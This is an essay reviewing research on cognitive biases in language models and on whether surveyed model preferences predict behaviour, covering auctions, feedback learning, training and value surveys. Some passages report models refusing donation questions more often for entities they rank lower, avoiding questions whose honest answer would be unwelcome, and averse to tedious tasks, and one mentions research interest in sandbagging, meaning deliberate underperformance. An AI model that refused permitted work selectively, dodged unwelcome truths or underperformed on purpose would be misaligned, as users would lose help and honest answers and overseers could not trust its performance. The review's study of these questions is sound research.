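Newer models bid almost perfectly under the standard description of the rules, but one of them bid worse when given an equivalent description. Zhu and colleagues reworded the payment rule to say that a bidder's "price to win" is the highest bid placed by anyone else. Claude Sonnet 5 had bid exactly its value under the standard wording, but under the new wording it missed that value by an average of $8.70. In many of its plans, it worked out the best strategy for an auction in which winners pay their own bid, which with three bidders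 is to bid two-thirds of the item's value, or $20 for an item worth $30. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. This is a framing effect, but it came from a misreading of the rules and didn't involve gains and losses.

### Does acting change the bias, or only the cues?

None of these experiments tests the same models on the same gain–loss or ownership problem both as a question and as a task to carry out. Wang and Zhang write that isolated prompts amplify framing effects compared with interactive settings, but each of their own trials is a single request and reply. Halimeh and colleagues argue that a bias in a model's answers may not persist when the model has to read a page, plan and click. They also cite a 2025 study by Bösch in which the decoy effect did persist, meaning that adding an inferior option still made a similar but better one more attractive.

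In most of the studies, the agentic version differs from a survey question in many ways besides requiring the model to act. The store adds badges and ratings, the negotiation adds an opponent with a strategy, and the heavy role-play adds a divorce. Any of these additions could cause a larger bias. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination in agents' decisions, is better controlled. It presents the same personal profile with different instructions, such as deciding directly, reasoning first or simulating a panel of reviewers, and includes a control for prompt length. However, each condition is still a single call to the model, so it tests the effect of agents' instructions more than the effect of acting.

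The auction study by Zhu and colleagues offers the closest comparison for this question. They ran the same auction in two formats: the model either submitted a single sealed bid or decided at each step of a rising price whether to stay or leave. Both formats used the same rule to award the item and set the price. The model didn't learn when its rivals left, so the rising-price format gave it no extra information about the item's value.

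| Average bid minus value | One sealed bid | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The errors shrank in all four models, and the very large ones mostly disappeared. This is probably because each step of the rising auction requires an easier decision. The bidder only has to compare the current price with what the item is worth to her, whereas a sealed bidder has to see why bidding low doesn't lower the price she pays.

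A better explanation in the prompt achieved part of the gain from the step-by-step format. When Zhu and colleagues explained what happens after a winning bid and after a losing one, and added that the bid decides only who wins, the average error in sealed bids fell from $2.67 to $1.13, compared with about $0.50 in the step-by-step format. Adding more to think about did not help by itself, as prompts to consider what rivals might bid increased the errors. The improvement therefore seems to depend more on how clearly the format shows the consequences of a choice than on whether the model acts. A shop page with a preselected product and a bestseller badge has the opposite effect, because it gives the agent a reason to stop before comparing anything.

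The step-by-step format corrected a misunderstanding of the rules, but framing effects may have a different cause. Zhu and colleagues tested the gain, loss and endowment wordings only with sealed bids, so we can't tell from their results whether acting in steps would also weaken the effects of those wordings.

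## Do models lose their biases through repeated choices and feedback?

A language model can gain experience within a conversation or through training. Within a conversation, it can use the results of its earlier choices to adjust later ones, but the next conversation starts without those results unless someone adds them to the prompt. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the effects carry over to every later conversation.

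A trader's years in a market resemble a model's training, because what she learns stays with her and may even affect how she treats goods she has never traded. The closest form of training is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and the rewarded ones become more likely. Training on ordinary text is more like reading about markets, and feedback within a single conversation is more like a single afternoon of trading.

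### Learning from payoffs within a conversation

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, studied the afternoon kind of experience. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people choose between the same two options 100 times. Nobody knew the odds, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid. In one task, A always paid 0, while B paid 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise lost 10. On average, B loses points:

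$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-10) = -0.1$$

People still chose B 71% of the time. The models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how it received the history. In a mirrored task, B usually lost 1 point but had a 10% chance of gaining 10 points, which made it slightly better than A on average. People chose B only 28% of the time, and the models chose it 14% to 49% of the time.

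Both people and models therefore acted as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. Prospect theory predicts that people give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds instead of learning them from results.

The models' average choices look similar to people's, but their round-by-round choices differ. The models reacted strongly in the round after a rare event and then behaved almost as if it had never happened. Depending on the set-up, 78% to 91% of their choices matched a rule that picks whichever option paid more in the previous round, compared with 67% of people's choices.

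People reacted to surprises in a way that the models did not. After choosing B and losing 10, 33% switched to A, compared with 22% after an ordinary gain. This seems sensible, but people who had chosen A also became more likely to switch to B after seeing B lose 10 (58% compared with 48%). People were least sensitive to a rare event three rounds after it happened, and then became more sensitive again. Horowitz and Plonsky think that people look for patterns in the payoffs, even when there are none.

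A short sequence shows how two different rules can produce the same average. Suppose A always pays 0 and B loses 10 points in round 3:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B pays | 1 | 1 | −10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last-round rule | B | B | B | A | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| Pattern rule | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | A | B |

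The last-round rule avoids B immediately after the loss. The pattern rule predicts losses six rounds apart, so it avoids B in round 9. Both choose B nine times out of ten and finish with −2 points. But if losses came every six rounds, only the pattern rule would avoid them. A model that matches people's average bias may therefore respond quite differently from people when the payoffs change.

Feedback did little to correct the underweighting of rare events. In the task with the losing gamble, people improved over the 100 rounds, as did one version of Gemini that received a complete list of past results with every prompt, but both still favoured the gamble in the last 20 rounds. In an easier task, where B paid 8 whenever A paid 6 and both otherwise paid nothing, that version chose B 96% of the time, compared with 67% for the version that had only the chat history.

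The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out the average payoffs before choosing, which may partly explain their reliance on the last result. They were also small models from 2024, and others have learned better from feedback. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which offer larger immediate rewards but pay less in the long run. All five models outscored the 120 human players, and all except GPT-4o also learned faster.

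The same four faster learners showed more loss aversion than people, according to a model that Li and colleagues fitted to the choices. A strong reaction to penalties may help in this task, because it steers players away from the bad decks. A language model can therefore learn well from feedback without becoming less sensitive to losses.

### Stated odds and payoff histories

Choices can also change when a record of results replaces stated odds. Ge and colleagues gave their 20 models and 360 people the same gambles in both forms. A gamble with a 70% chance of $100, for example, could appear as a list of 20 payoffs, 15 of them $100 and the rest nothing. The models only read these histories and made one choice, so they could not learn from their own decisions.

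Ge and colleagues compared the models' choices with those of a risk-neutral chooser. Across stated odds and histories combined, the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 or higher with this benchmark, while the leading conversational models were below 0.5. All of these models were further from the benchmark with histories than with stated odds. The difference was modest for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but large for the conversational models. It was also large for most of the smaller open reasoning models, so their apparent rationality depended partly on having the odds written out.

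Part of this gap may come from small, unrepresentative samples rather than from errors by the models. If an option has a 70% chance of winning but its history shows 15 wins in 20, a model that calculates correctly would estimate 75% and could choose differently from the benchmark. Many models came closer to the benchmark with 100 payoffs than with 20, which fits this explanation.

People moved towards the benchmark when they saw histories. Ge and colleagues fitted a behavioural model in which a higher number means that someone more reliably picks the option the model values more. With stated odds, people scored 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, so their choices between losses were close to random. With histories, they scored 7 for both. GPT-4.1 scored 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses with stated odds, but 0.01 for gains and 39 for losses with histories, so its imbalance reversed. Several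 of these estimates are at the lowest value the method allowed, and Ge and colleagues advise against reading them precisely. Still, the estimates suggest that seeing outcomes can even out how people treat gains and losses without doing the same for a conversational model.

### Does a biased user make a model more biased?

A conversation also exposes a model to the user's reasoning. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested eight models on nine biases, including framing and loss aversion. They gave each model the same decisions with no earlier message, after a neutral user message, and after a message that showed one of the nine biases.

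Compared with no message, a biased message increased the average size of the bias in six of the eight models, by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most of them were more biased after a neutral message than after a biased one. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 0.35 with no message, 0.44 after a neutral one and 0.40 after a biased one. Claude 3.5 Haiku was less biased after either message, scoring 0.39, 0.29 and 0.33 in the same order. Having a conversation at all therefore affected the scores more than the user's bias did. Models also didn't tend to copy the particular bias they had just read. For example, a message from a user who fell for a framing effect didn't make them especially prone to framing.

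Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an openly biased message may trigger resistance that models learned in training. But their measure ignores the direction of the bias, so an extra message could produce the overall increase just by making the answers more erratic. For example, a model whose scores on two problems moved from 0.1 and −0.1 to 0.3 and −0.3 would look more biased, although its average would still be zero. The study also covers only one exchange, so it doesn't show whether a bias builds up over a long conversation.

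*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) studied status quo bias, a preference for the current arrangement similar to the endowment effect. About 1,100 people made decisions after either an easy chat or one that required arithmetic and memory. After the easy chat, 70% chose a job at College A when they already worked there, compared with 53% when they worked at College B. The harder chat did not significantly change the bias.

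When told to act as these participants, GPT-4.1 greatly exaggerated the bias in the job decision, to about the same degree after both chats. In a decision about a road-safety budget, however, its bias was much smaller after the harder chat. These results mainly measure how well the model imitates people. But GPT-4.1 was still biased in a separate test without the role or the earlier chat.

### Agents that keep notes

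Agents can use stored notes to carry lessons from one decision to the next. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had 14 models trade a simulated share for 3 practice rounds and 20 main rounds. Each round, the models updated one file with their plans and another with lessons from past mistakes. They still showed a strong disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen and hold on to those that have fallen. This is a mistake for a trader whose decisions should depend on future returns rather than the price she paid.

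All the agents had the same practice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been more biased without it. It did show that prompts designed to suppress particular biases made price bubbles smaller, and that prompts designed to strengthen those biases made the bubbles larger.

Memory can also make traders in a market appear to be learning. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) found that prices in markets of language models converged only when the models could remember at least three rounds. But prices can converge without traders learning what a good is worth to them, as they did in the vinegar markets.

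More feedback doesn't reliably improve an agent's decisions. In *AutoVend* (2026), language-model agents ran a simulated vending business for months. In 13 of 15 runs, their assets grew more slowly in days 136–165 than in days 16–45. This happened even though several agents got better at particular tasks, such as pricing or limiting waste. But conditions in the simulation changed, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents' decisions got worse.

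Feedback can be hard to interpret. *EvolveTrade* (2026) describes a trading agent that revises its strategy using records of its decisions, its reasons and the results. A loss may come from poor analysis or bad luck. An agent that escalates its commitment to a failing project could likewise treat a bad year as temporary and invest more.

### Does training remove biases?

The available evidence suggests that pretraining, a model's first round of training on large amounts of text, shapes its biases more than later fine-tuning on examples of how to follow instructions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two older open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's examples and measured 32 biases, including framing and loss aversion. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning examples.

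Fine-tuning still changed individual biases, though not always in the same direction. In the models' original versions, it raised T5's score for the certainty effect (the extra appeal of a sure outcome) from 0.09 to 0.17 but lowered OLMo's from 0 to −0.13.

Reinforcement learning is closer to a trader's experience because the model's own choices determine its rewards. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested it on Google's Gemma 2 models, using simulated buttons with different average rewards. Before this training, the smallest model tried only 40% of ten buttons in 50 rounds, and the larger ones tried 65%. When one button appeared many times in the history, the smallest model chose it 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. Delaney and colleagues describe a similar problem for people, who never find out that they like something if they don't try it.

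Reinforcement learning made the models explore more and act more often on their own correct reasoning, though they still explored too little. Training with rewards can therefore reduce poor decision habits, at least on tasks like those used in training.

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to counter the tendency to follow a claimed majority. They added statements such as "90% of people choose X" to questions with two possible answers, and made the majority's answer right exactly half the time, so a model that always followed it would do no better than guessing. The reward also penalised following a wrong majority and gave no bonus for agreeing with a right one.

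After this training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions with misleading cues rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. The model also became better at ignoring irrelevant information, which the training had not covered. Instructing the model to resist bias, without training it, had lowered its accuracy on cue-free validation questions from 66% to 41%.

This method needs questions with a correct answer, which the disease problem doesn't have. A developer could instead reward a model for making the same choice under both wordings. But always taking the sure option and always gambling would earn the same reward, so the training would make the model consistent without showing which option it "really" preferred. The same ambiguity arose when markets with harsh penalties eliminated preference reversals in people.

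Training on real outcomes doesn't guarantee resistance to framing either. Imperatrice and colleagues studied Jev, which was trained to give probabilities that match how often things actually happen. It still gave the gamble a much higher probability under the loss wording of the classic problem. There was no version of Jev without this training to compare it with, so the training may have reduced a larger effect.

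Training can also pass on human biases, since developers often reward models for answers that people prefer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving less weight to a person's judgment when the answer they preferred appears biased.

Reasoning models' resistance to framing may not come from practice. Ge and colleagues compared open models at successive stages of training and found no systematic effect from the later stages, including reinforcement learning, in which models learn from feedback on their own outputs. They suggest that the difference between reasoning and conversational models may arise earlier, when models learn to imitate worked examples.

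No one appears to have run a close equivalent of List's randomised experience experiment on language models, or otherwise isolated the effect of trading practice on a model's endowment effect. Researchers could take identical copies of one model, train a random half of them to trade for profit, and then give every copy a swap test with goods that did not appear in the training. Rewarding profit instead of the number of trades would avoid simply teaching the model to swap, which is a weakness of List's design. The researchers would first need a model that has an endowment effect, since the models Tak and colleagues tested gave lower selling prices than buying prices for the same item.

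## Do preferences measured by survey predict what models do?

The experiments so far tested whether a model's biases change with the stakes, the setting or experience. A similar question applies to tests of a model's values, in which researchers ask a model many times which of two outcomes it prefers and treat the pattern of answers as evidence of what it would pursue. The answers are good evidence only if a model that favours an outcome in a survey also favours it when it gives advice, picks a task or does some work.

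### From pairwise answers to a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran an influential survey of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

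They then converted these shares into utilities, numbers that represent how much the model favours each outcome. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The chance that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

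The function $\Phi$ turns a difference in utility into a probability. For example, a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 84%.

Suppose the outcomes are receiving a horse, a kayak or a parrot, and every variance is one half, so the denominator is 1. A model picks the horse over the kayak 84% of the time and the kayak over the parrot 69% of the time. If we set the parrot's utility at 0, the kayak's is 0.5 and the horse's is 1.5. These utilities imply that the model will pick the horse over the parrot 93% of the time, because $\Phi(1.5) \approx 0.93$. A researcher can test this prediction by leaving the third pair out when fitting the utilities. If the model usually picks the parrot instead, its preferences form a cycle and no set of utilities fits them.

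Circular preferences were rare in the largest models, at less than 1% of randomly chosen triples. The rankings can also imply alarming trade-offs. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

They also argue that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions. Their evidence is that the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. These questions were hypothetical, so the answers are still stated preferences.

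### Do preferred outcomes motivate better work?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They surveyed seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, about outcomes that were either policies or lives saved, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from a terminal illness or 60 giant pandas from dying. The resulting rankings predicted held-out answers with 94.4% accuracy on average, and never less than 88.9%.

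The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations from Chinese and reports on technical failures. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which of the two texts was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

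Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. The margin of error gives a range of 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is consistent with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain.

Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons on the same tasks. In one they added a direct request for effort, in another they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", and in the last they said the sponsor would fund something harmful. The table shows how often the first text in each comparison won.

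| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Request for effort or no request | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

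### What does the null result rule out?

The models wrote better when asked for effort, and the judges could tell, so the models were probably not already doing their best. To check this directly, Zhou and Ackerman compared texts written for preferred outcomes with the ordinary texts, which had lost easily to those written with a request for effort. The texts written for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time.

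Weak preferences don't seem to be the explanation either. Larger differences in utility did not produce higher win rates, and models wrote no better in a competition to save 1,000 lives than in one with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing their essays made no difference.

The preferred outcomes also had almost no effect on length, a rough sign of effort. On average, a request for effort made essays 17 words longer and failure reports 66 words longer, while a preferred outcome added 0.3 words to essays and 1.6 to failure reports.

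However, the result doesn't show that the models are indifferent to the outcomes. Nobody was going to fund those outcomes, and the models may have treated the sponsor as part of the exercise. They evidently didn't ignore the sponsor altogether, because they wrote worse when the cause was harmful. But they may have been responding to harmful words in the prompt, as they would to a harmful request, without believing that their writing would have real consequences.

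The results for the harmful causes also suggest that the survey covered too narrow a range of outcomes. In three of the four sets, even the lowest-ranked outcomes saved lives. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes separately, because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. If a survey had included these causes and the models had ranked them at the bottom, it would have predicted some of the drop in quality.

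A preference can also affect what a model chooses without affecting how well it works, as Nahum and colleagues found with promised rewards. In an online discussion of the new study, *do llms have desires*, one of the researchers says that when models choose the tasks they say they like, their stated liking may be a prediction of how well they will do. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

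Their experiment is therefore good evidence that survey preferences don't act as a general incentive for these models, at least when the stakes are only described. It's weaker evidence about decisions where a model could simply pick the outcome it ranks higher. They didn't test the most advanced models because of cost.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, compared survey answers with several kinds of behaviour. They asked five unnamed leading models to choose between all pairs of 72 possible donation recipients and to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. A rank correlation of 1 means identical orders, 0 means unrelated orders, and −1 means reversed orders.

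In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two entities to donate to. The order implied by this advice correlated with the survey order at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided a hypothetical $100,000 among the 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are similar questions. The donation prompt also said that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own preferences. Still, many people ask chatbots for advice, so it is worth predicting what advice they will give.

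Refusals provide a stronger test because the researchers did not ask for them. Slama and colleagues repeated the donation questions without the prompting techniques they had used to discourage refusals. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three models also explained their refusals differently, calling the choice a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals about the least preferred entities, compared with 96% to 99% for the most preferred.

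The survey preferences poorly predicted how well the models worked. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the strongest positive relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

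Slama and colleagues also gave the models tools, set them 53 research tasks and 16 hacking challenges, and found no difference between work for preferred and less preferred entities. The test covered only ten entities, with five attempts per task for each, so it could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers were interested in sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, but note that they did not measure it directly. Their accuracy results still fit Zhou and Ackerman's, because in both studies surveyed preferences had little or no effect on how well the models worked.

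### Making models do the task they choose

In surveys and studies that promise donations, the model has nothing to do after it answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks on the first line of their response and then start the chosen one. This is about as close as a study of models has come to giving a choice real consequences, though it is unclear whether extra work is a burden to a model.

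In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 40 or 80 items. Half of the tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and half were creative, such as writing crossword clues. Most models chose the shorter version more often for the tedious tasks, even when both kinds of task required the same amount of text, so length alone doesn't explain their choices.

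This aversion to tedious work was stronger in more capable models. The correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that didn't reason, though the weaker correlation could be due to chance. Developers train models to do useful work, much of which is tedious, so Wang and colleagues doubt that training objectives explain the aversion, although they had no versions of the models from before this training to compare.

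In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. By a rough calculation from the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar one. This avoidance would be hard to find from the models' answers alone, because it affects which questions they answer.

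A model's writing can also be a poor guide to how it uses tools. Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything they liked, and 84% of the essays were contemplative. Many covered the same topics, such as memory and attention. When the models had free time with a web browser and a command line, they did different things. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

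Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. On the questions, circular preferences became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. But some models often picked an option because of its position, which can make their choices circular even if they have no preferences about the content. Leaving out the models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. On occupational tasks, such as work in real estate or finance, the correlation was only −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

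### Is a choice in a story a revealed preference?

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, had already claimed to compare stated and revealed preferences in models. They treated a model's answers to general questions as its stated preferences, and its related choices in a story as its revealed preferences. GPT-4.1, for example, said that it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In a story where it controlled a driverless car, it chose to swerve into one person to save five pedestrians, but not when swerving would hit two people.

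Wang and colleagues reject this description because the model had no reason to think it was controlling a real car. By their standard, Gu and colleagues compared two kinds of stated preference and found that adding detail changes the model's answer.

The answers about the car may not conflict, because someone can accept sacrificing one person to save five without accepting the sacrifice of two. In another case, the general question was whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, and in the story the model chose a partner as a fictional man or woman. The general answer is a belief about what most people do, not a preference, so a different choice in the story doesn't contradict it.

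This distinction also limits what we can learn about surveys from the experiment by Wang and colleagues. They made the models carry out their choices, but did not report a matching set of choices that the models knew they wouldn't have to carry out. Their results show that models have consistent preferences between tasks, but we don't know whether a survey of hypothetical choices would have found the same preferences.

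### Letting models answer "depends"

Most of these surveys force a model to choose, even if it has no clear preference. Gu and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick a side, but it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so they had to leave it out of their comparison.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much forced choice affects the results. They asked 24 models to compare pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They then gave the models 3,000 moral dilemmas in which these values conflict, and ranked the values according to the models' choices. The dilemmas test whether abstract answers predict choices in a more detailed setting, but they are stories too, so by Wang and colleagues' standard they don't reveal preferences either.

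Mahajan and colleagues compared three versions of the test:

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely between models |
| May answer "depends" or "equal" | Must choose | Much higher in many models |
| May answer "depends" or "equal" | May answer "depends" or "equal" | Near zero or negative in many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could answer the abstract questions neutrally but still had to choose in the dilemmas.

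A likely reason is that a forced choice makes a weak preference look like a strong one. The researchers set the models to always give their most likely answer, so a model that favours truthfulness 51 to 49 would choose it as consistently as one that favours it 99 to 1. If the model can answer "depends", many close cases drop out and the ranking reflects its stronger preferences.

When the models could stay neutral in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so these rankings were based on the few dilemmas where a model took a side. A correlation near zero may therefore mean that a model expressed too few clear preferences to produce a meaningful ranking, and it doesn't show that the model acted against its stated values.

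The version that matters most depends on how people use the model. A chatbot can tell a user that the answer depends on the circumstances, but an agent often has to choose, so its behaviour may be closer to the choices models make in the forced dilemmas. In that case, a survey that allows neutral answers could predict the agent's behaviour better, even though it leaves many comparisons undecided.

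Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring the two rankings closer by putting each model's own stated ranking in its instructions before the dilemmas. This rarely helped, and in the Claude models it reduced agreement.

### Generous in surveys, selfish in games

A survey can also miss how a model balances several goals at once. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave 15 choice tests, most of them standard in research on people, to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The tests included dividing money with someone else and trading money for environmental benefits. The models then played three games in which their own earnings could conflict with a partner's earnings and with the environment.

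In one of the games, each player receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared project. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to her and 0.8 to her partner. Contributing one costs her 0.6 tokens and gives her partner 0.8. If $a$ is the share of her concern that goes to her partner, and she cares only about the two players' earnings, she should contribute when

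$$0.8a - 0.6(1-a) > 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad a > 0.43$$

In the choice tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's earnings ($a$ of about 0.5), so they should contribute in this example. But the value of $a$ that best fitted their play was close to zero in all three games. The weight they gave the environment was also much lower in the games than in the choice tests, though it did not always fall to zero.

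Poor planning could make a generous player look selfish, so Abels and colleagues analyzed the final round separately, since it leaves nothing to plan for. The models still earned more for themselves than the choice tests predicted. Their play in one game predicted their play in another better than the choice tests did, especially the weight they gave to money and the environment.

The choice tests predicted behavior in the games much better when the models were told what to value. Models told to care only about themselves had an average $a$ of 0.01 in the choice tests and 0.05 in the games. For models told to care only about their partner, the averages were 0.96 and 0.93. A survey may therefore detect priorities clearly given to a model, but miss what the model does by default.

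The tokens were imaginary in the games too, so this is not a comparison of hypothetical and real stakes. The models may have learned from human text that people try to win games but answer questions about sharing money generously. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so they couldn't check how much the wording mattered. If the word "game" makes a model act selfishly, a survey could still predict its behaviour in a workplace where nobody uses that word.

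### Which behaviours do surveys predict?

Surveys predict a model's behaviour best when the behaviour closely resembles the survey. Rankings from pairwise choices are very good at predicting further pairwise choices and donation advice, and fairly good at predicting which donation questions a model will refuse. They predict little about how well it will write or answer factual questions, and the choice tests were misleading about how models without special instructions would play the games. There is too little evidence to tell whether surveys predict behaviour on longer tasks with tools.

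Asking a model directly about its priorities doesn't solve the problem. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models diagnose patients from written records and estimate the probability that each was ill. They used these answers to work out how the models weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. Suppose a model says that missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it must answer yes or no, it should diagnose the illness whenever its estimated probability is above 10%. If it does so only above 50%, its decisions treat the two errors as equally bad.

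All the models the researchers tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, had trouble describing the priorities that best explained their own decisions. Priorities inferred from the models' decisions described their actions substantially better than the priorities they stated, partly because the researchers chose the inferred priorities to fit those decisions. Even so, a hospital concerned about missed diagnoses would learn more by giving a model test cases than by asking how much weight it gives to avoiding them. The study's cases were also hypothetical, so the advantage came from asking about specific decisions and did not depend on real consequences.

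None of these studies gave models the same choices both in a survey and with real consequences. Wang and colleagues' tasks would make this easy. Researchers could ask one set of copies of a model whether they would prefer to convert 40 temperatures or 80, without making them do the work, and give another set the same choice but make them do the work they chose. The difference between the two sets' choices would be the hypothetical bias in the model's aversion to tedious work.

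## What follows for inferring a model's goals from its answers?

A goal is an outcome that someone tends to bring about by whatever means are available. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines desire similarly, as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to bring something about if one's beliefs were true. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) applies his definition to language models. A survey records only one kind of act, giving an answer, so inferring a goal from the answers requires an argument.

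Two arguments are tempting, and they start from opposite findings. The allowance argument excuses a model whose answers are inconsistent:

1. People's answers to survey questions are inconsistent.
2. The inconsistency fades when the choice matters.
3. Inconsistent survey answers are therefore no evidence that people lack goals.
4. Models deserve the same allowance as people.
5. A model's inconsistent survey answers are therefore no evidence that it lacks goals.

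The consistency argument starts from a model whose answers fit together:

1. The model's survey answers are consistent.
2. A chooser with consistent answers has goals, and the answers show what they are.
3. Goals guide actions.
4. The goals in the model's answers will therefore guide its actions.

### Does the allowance extend to models?

Premise 2 of the allowance argument holds for some biases but not others. Experience with trading reduces the endowment effect, but philosophers show large framing effects, and playing for a month's income widened the gap in the Allais paradox.

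People's biased survey answers wouldn't show that they lack goals, even if the biases never faded. A philosopher may gamble more when a problem mentions deaths, but we know she has goals from the rest of her life, where she applies for jobs, saves for a house and tries another route when the first one fails.

The same allowance therefore applies to a model only if there is similar evidence about the rest of its behaviour. Even then, the allowance removes an objection to saying that the model has goals but gives no reason to think that it does.

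### Are consistent answers a sign of goals?

Models' answers are consistent in some surveys but not in others. Rankings from pairwise choices predict further pairwise choices very well. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) instead asked six models to express a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels as amounts of money. If a model judges that a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $240 for another, it should also judge that $60 would make her indifferent to swapping them. The models' judgments showed large mismatches of this kind, so no single utility function could reproduce them. These judgments were about a person's preferences, so they don't show that a model's own preferences are inconsistent.

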